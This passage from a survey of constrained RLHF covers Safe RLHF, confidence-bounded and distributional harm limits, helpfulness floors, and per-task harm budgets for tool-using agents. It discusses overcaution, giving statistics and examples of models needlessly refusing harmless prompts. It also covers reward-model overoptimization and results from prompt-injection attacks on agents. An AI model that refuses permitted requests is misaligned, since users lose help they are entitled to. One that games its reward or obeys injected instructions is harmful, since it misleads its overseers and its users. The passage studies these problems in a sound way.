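Methods for training language models to be helpful within harm limits build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to increase its reward score minus a penalty. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which measures how much the two models' response probabilities differ.

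A single reward model scores helpfulness and harm together, even when they conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer would be more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. They therefore asked workers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and safety. The workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

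### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues train a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harm rankings. Workers also label each response as safe or harmful, and these labels push the cost above zero for harmful responses and below zero for safe ones. Ideally, no response would have a positive cost. That is hard to enforce, so Safe RLHF limits the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d,

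where x is the prompt, y is the response and d is a safety margin. The language model maximises R − λC with the KL penalty, and the multiplier λ changes as training proceeds:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(E[C] + d).

In the third round of training, λ started at 1, with α = 0.04 and d = 3. An average cost of 2 would be 5 above the limit of −d = −3 and would raise λ to e^0.2, or about 1.22, in one update.

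The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds, human evaluators judged 2.45% of responses harmful. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Many of the evaluation prompts were designed to provoke harmful responses, so the 2.45% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would see one.

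Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should do as well as the multiplier, because the KL penalty makes the best mixture of responses unique. This prevents ties like the one between the vehicle's Long and Short plans under a fixed penalty. The fixed weights probably did worse because the right weight is hard to find and train with.

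Many later methods keep this objective but reach it differently. *BSO* (2026) lists several, including SACPO and SafeDPO, that learn more directly from the preference data. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates a response. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images.

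### What an average harm score measures

A limit on the average harm score is weaker than a limit on the probability of failure. A failure counts as 1 and nothing can offset it, but harm scores can be negative, so safe responses can offset a harmful one. If nine responses score −2 and the tenth scores 18, the average is 0. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), the starting model had an average harm score of about 0, although the cost model rated only 55% of its responses as safe. The starting model would have met a limit of 0 unchanged, so they set the limit for Safe RLHF at −10.

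The scores can also be wrong. In the later rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified about 15% of test responses, so confirming a harm rate of 2.45% required human judges. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost model reacts to keywords. It gave unsafe ratings to a response that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith, and to another that refused to help obtain government secrets but contained the words "dangerous and unethical".

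Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to ranking, which forces the cost model to score one response as more harmful even when both are safe. Five responses to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero. They instead train a classifier on safety labels alone, with scores between 0 and 1. If these scores are well calibrated, their average is close to the share of harmful responses, which restores the link to a probability of failure. The classifier agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

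Pandit and colleagues also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to harm above the limit. With a risk limit of 0.05 and no randomisation, the vehicle would choose Middle whenever this penalty exceeded 60 per unit of excess risk, whereas no ordinary penalty would make it choose Middle. The excess harm is at most the range of possible rewards divided by the penalty. If rewards span 10 points, the penalty must be at least 1,000 for this bound to guarantee an excess of no more than 0.01. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate penalty in their tests, so the bound does not ensure a small excess there. Human judges preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons.

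### Confidence and the worst responses

A model can meet its harm limit on the training prompts by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, which applies the held-out test that Thomas and colleagues used for policies learned from recorded runs. The test puts an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. Training uses a pessimistic estimate of that cost to make the model more likely to pass.

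With a permitted error rate of 10%, HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. A method with a true error rate of 9.5% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials did not show whether the test catches unsafe models. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF for helpfulness 55% of the time and Safe RLHF 30% of the time. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

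The guarantee covers the average output of the cost model, not harm itself, and holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model only on comparisons, which determine the difference between two scores but not the zero point, so a limit of 0 has no fixed meaning unless someone calibrates it. If a new model fails the test, returning to the starting model may not be safe, as Alpaca-7B's harm rate shows.

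RAD, the method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares the full distribution of the new model's harm scores with that of the starting model. It sorts each model's scores from least to most harmful and compares them rank by rank. Each rank counts as the reduction in harm, or as zero if the new model is no less harmful there. Training maximises helpfulness while requiring the average over all ranks to be at least κ. With κ = 10, a model could meet this requirement by improving half of the ranks by 20 points while becoming worse at the most harmful end. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the new model to be no more harmful than the starting model at any rank, which they expect to happen during training.

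Some versions of RAD put more weight on the most harmful responses. The version that counts only the worst responses gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, as judged by the cost model. But its average harm score was higher than Safe RLHF's, so a limit on average harm would have favored Safe RLHF. It was also less helpful than Safe RLHF. Two of the seven versions of RAD gave safe answers less often than Safe RLHF, at 92% and 88%.

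### Refusal as the idle policy

Dai and colleagues point out that a refusal can be safe but unhelpful. In Safe RLHF, only the helpfulness objective discourages refusing everything. Even a model that maximises helpfulness correctly may refuse many harmless requests if it cannot distinguish them from harmful ones.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, 900 are plainly harmless, 60 are harmless but look dangerous, and 40 are malicious. The model cannot tell the last two groups apart, and at most 1% of all prompts may receive a harmful answer. It can then answer only 10 of the malicious prompts, and therefore only a quarter of the 100 prompts in those two groups. As a result, it refuses 45 of the 60 harmless prompts that look dangerous.

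Tests of needless refusal use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example "how to kill a Python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. It sends a model many such prompts and has another language model judge the responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) warns that strengthening safety training to reject more toxic prompts can also make a model refuse far more harmless prompts that resemble them. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), methods based on RLHF refused more non-toxic questions than the paper's own method, possibly because they had over-optimised for harmlessness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) found that methods focused on maximising harmlessness typically lost a lot of helpfulness.

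Some needless refusals can be avoided with little or no loss of safety. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when models wrongly refuse, their likely next words still include suitable ways to begin an answer. Adjusting how the model chooses among these words cut refusals of harmless prompts by 10.35% on average across five data sets, while refusals of malicious prompts rose by 0.13%. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested single prompts and longer conversations. They got four Llama models to answer more safe prompts by telling them to ignore the words that triggered refusals, rephrasing the prompts or shifting the models' attention, while keeping strong protection against unsafe prompts.

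These models were therefore below the frontier. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) links such refusals to errors near the boundary between prompts that a model treats as safe and unsafe. Requiring a minimum level of helpfulness would expose these errors, and a model might be able to meet that requirement without causing more harm.

### A floor on helpfulness

Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF, RAD and Pandit and colleagues' method all maximise helpfulness without requiring a minimum level of it. *AlphaAlign* (2025) adds a reward for helpfulness to its safety training and finds this reward crucial for preserving general abilities, but a policy can still give up helpfulness in exchange for safety. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) maximises one objective and sets minimum performance requirements for the others.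 If harmlessness is the objective and helpfulness is one of the requirements, this is a version of problem B.

The KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point but is a poor substitute for a minimum on expected reward. Suppose the starting model refuses half of the suspicious prompts, and the new model refuses all of them but is otherwise unchanged. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, on each suspicious prompt, but if these are a tenth of all prompts, the average divergence is only 0.07.

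A floor on helpfulness has to apply to the right prompts. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the model answers 915 of the 960 harmless ones, so it meets a floor of 95% even though it refuses three-quarters of the 60 harmless prompts that look dangerous. It would fail a requirement to answer half of those 60. Because it can't tell them from the malicious prompts, meeting that requirement would mean answering half of the malicious prompts too, which would break the harm limit. No policy can meet both requirements until the model learns to tell the prompts apart better. If it learned to recognise 20 of the 40 malicious prompts, it could refuse those, answer half of the remaining 80 suspicious prompts, and meet both requirements exactly.

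Setting the minimum helpfulness score at the starting model's score over all prompts might also force a new model to keep answering harmful requests. Dai and colleagues' workers ranked helpfulness without regard to harm, so a model that explains how to commit a murder can score well. Comparing the models only on harmless prompts would make more sense. HC-RLHF could do this with a second held-out test, though fewer new models would then pass.

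### Holding the reward at a threshold

A helpfulness floor can also be too high, because the score used to measure helpfulness only approximates it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied this problem using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. A second reward model was trained on labels from the first, and optimising too far for the second model's score could lower the gold-standard score.

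Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use thresholds to stop before this happens. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely its wording matched a person's actual reply, and the other measured whether its reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of text quality stood in for human judgement. As either score rose, this average first rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues estimated the pair of scores at which it peaked and used them as thresholds in four ways:

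| Requirement on each score | What training optimises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least the threshold | Closeness to the starting model | Nearly the best |
| Exactly the threshold | Closeness to the starting model | Best at the end of training |
| At most the threshold | A weighted sum of the scores | Worse, probably because training was less stable |
| Exactly the threshold | Nothing else | Worse than the first two |

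The first row is a reward floor. One of its scores kept rising past the threshold, which may explain why the exact target did slightly better. The last row resembles an aspiration set, since any policy that reaches the targets is acceptable. Its poor result is weak evidence against aspiration sets, because the method used fixed weights to penalise missed targets and had none of the safety criteria that Dima and colleagues add.

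When Moskovitz and colleagues set the exact targets 10% lower, quality levelled off too early, and when they set them 10% higher, training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. Estimating the thresholds jointly worked better than estimating each one separately, because the scores were correlated. Finding the thresholds requires some access to the true measure of quality, which in practice may mean paying people to rate responses. The experiments covered only one small model, one data set and two scores.

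*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the approach to a single reward model based on a language model. A developer who wants to set a minimum helpfulness score should check with fresh human ratings that responses at that score are really better, because raising the minimum may otherwise make the model worse.

### From single responses to long tasks

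In most of this work, the agent makes one decision. A language model writes a response one token at a time, but each token is just added to the text, and the response is scored only at the end. The HC-RLHF paper notes that RLHF usually treats the whole response as a single step. Dai and colleagues list Safe RLHF's restriction to one exchange as a limitation.

A harmful response also does not end the run, so a user can try again. As with the vehicle's daily trips, the chance of at least one failure grows with each attempt, and an attacker can choose prompts that work better than average. A limit on the average failure probability over a fixed set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a determined user.

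Agents that send messages, search files and use other tools are more like the vehicle, because each action changes what can happen next. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives such agents a hard limit on spending, but not on harm. *Physical AI* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which applies constrained MDPs to models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets a harm budget for a whole task. Its method, TAS, checks each step before the agent takes it, without retraining the model. TAS samples possible outcomes, scores their danger using fixed rules and another language model, and compares the average of the worst scores with the remaining budget. If earlier steps have used 14 of a budget of 20, TAS rejects a step whose worst outcomes average 8. The agent then tries other actions, and if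 they also fail, TAS returns a safe standard response and ends the task.

They tested TAS against attacks that try to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. These are the results for GPT-5.2, the newest model they tested, on the AgentDojo benchmark:

| Defence | Successful attacks (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78 | 76.91 |
| Progent | 6.13 | 76.92 |
| DRIFT | 5.09 | 41.53 |
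| Firewall | 4.86 | 64.34 |
| AgentSentinel | 4.41 | 14.59 |
| GuardAgent | 1.41 | 50.04 |
| TAS | 1.36 | 76.43 |

AgentSentinel meets a 5% limit on successful attacks, even though it removes most of the agent's usefulness. If utility must also be at least 75%, only TAS qualifies. The results for weaker models show why a low rate of successful attacks is not enough on its own. Without any defence, attacks on Llama3-70B succeeded only 0.18% of the time, but its utility was 10.98%.

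On another benchmark, TAS cut the average success rate of attacks in the user's prompt from 77% to 45%, and of attacks hidden in other data from 49% to 30%. Even the reduced rates are far above any limit someone would set for a vehicle. Sampling can also miss rare dangers. Pan and colleagues found that a smaller budget blocks more dangerous steps but also more harmless ones. TAS sets no minimum utility, so a user could tighten the budget until the agent gets little done.
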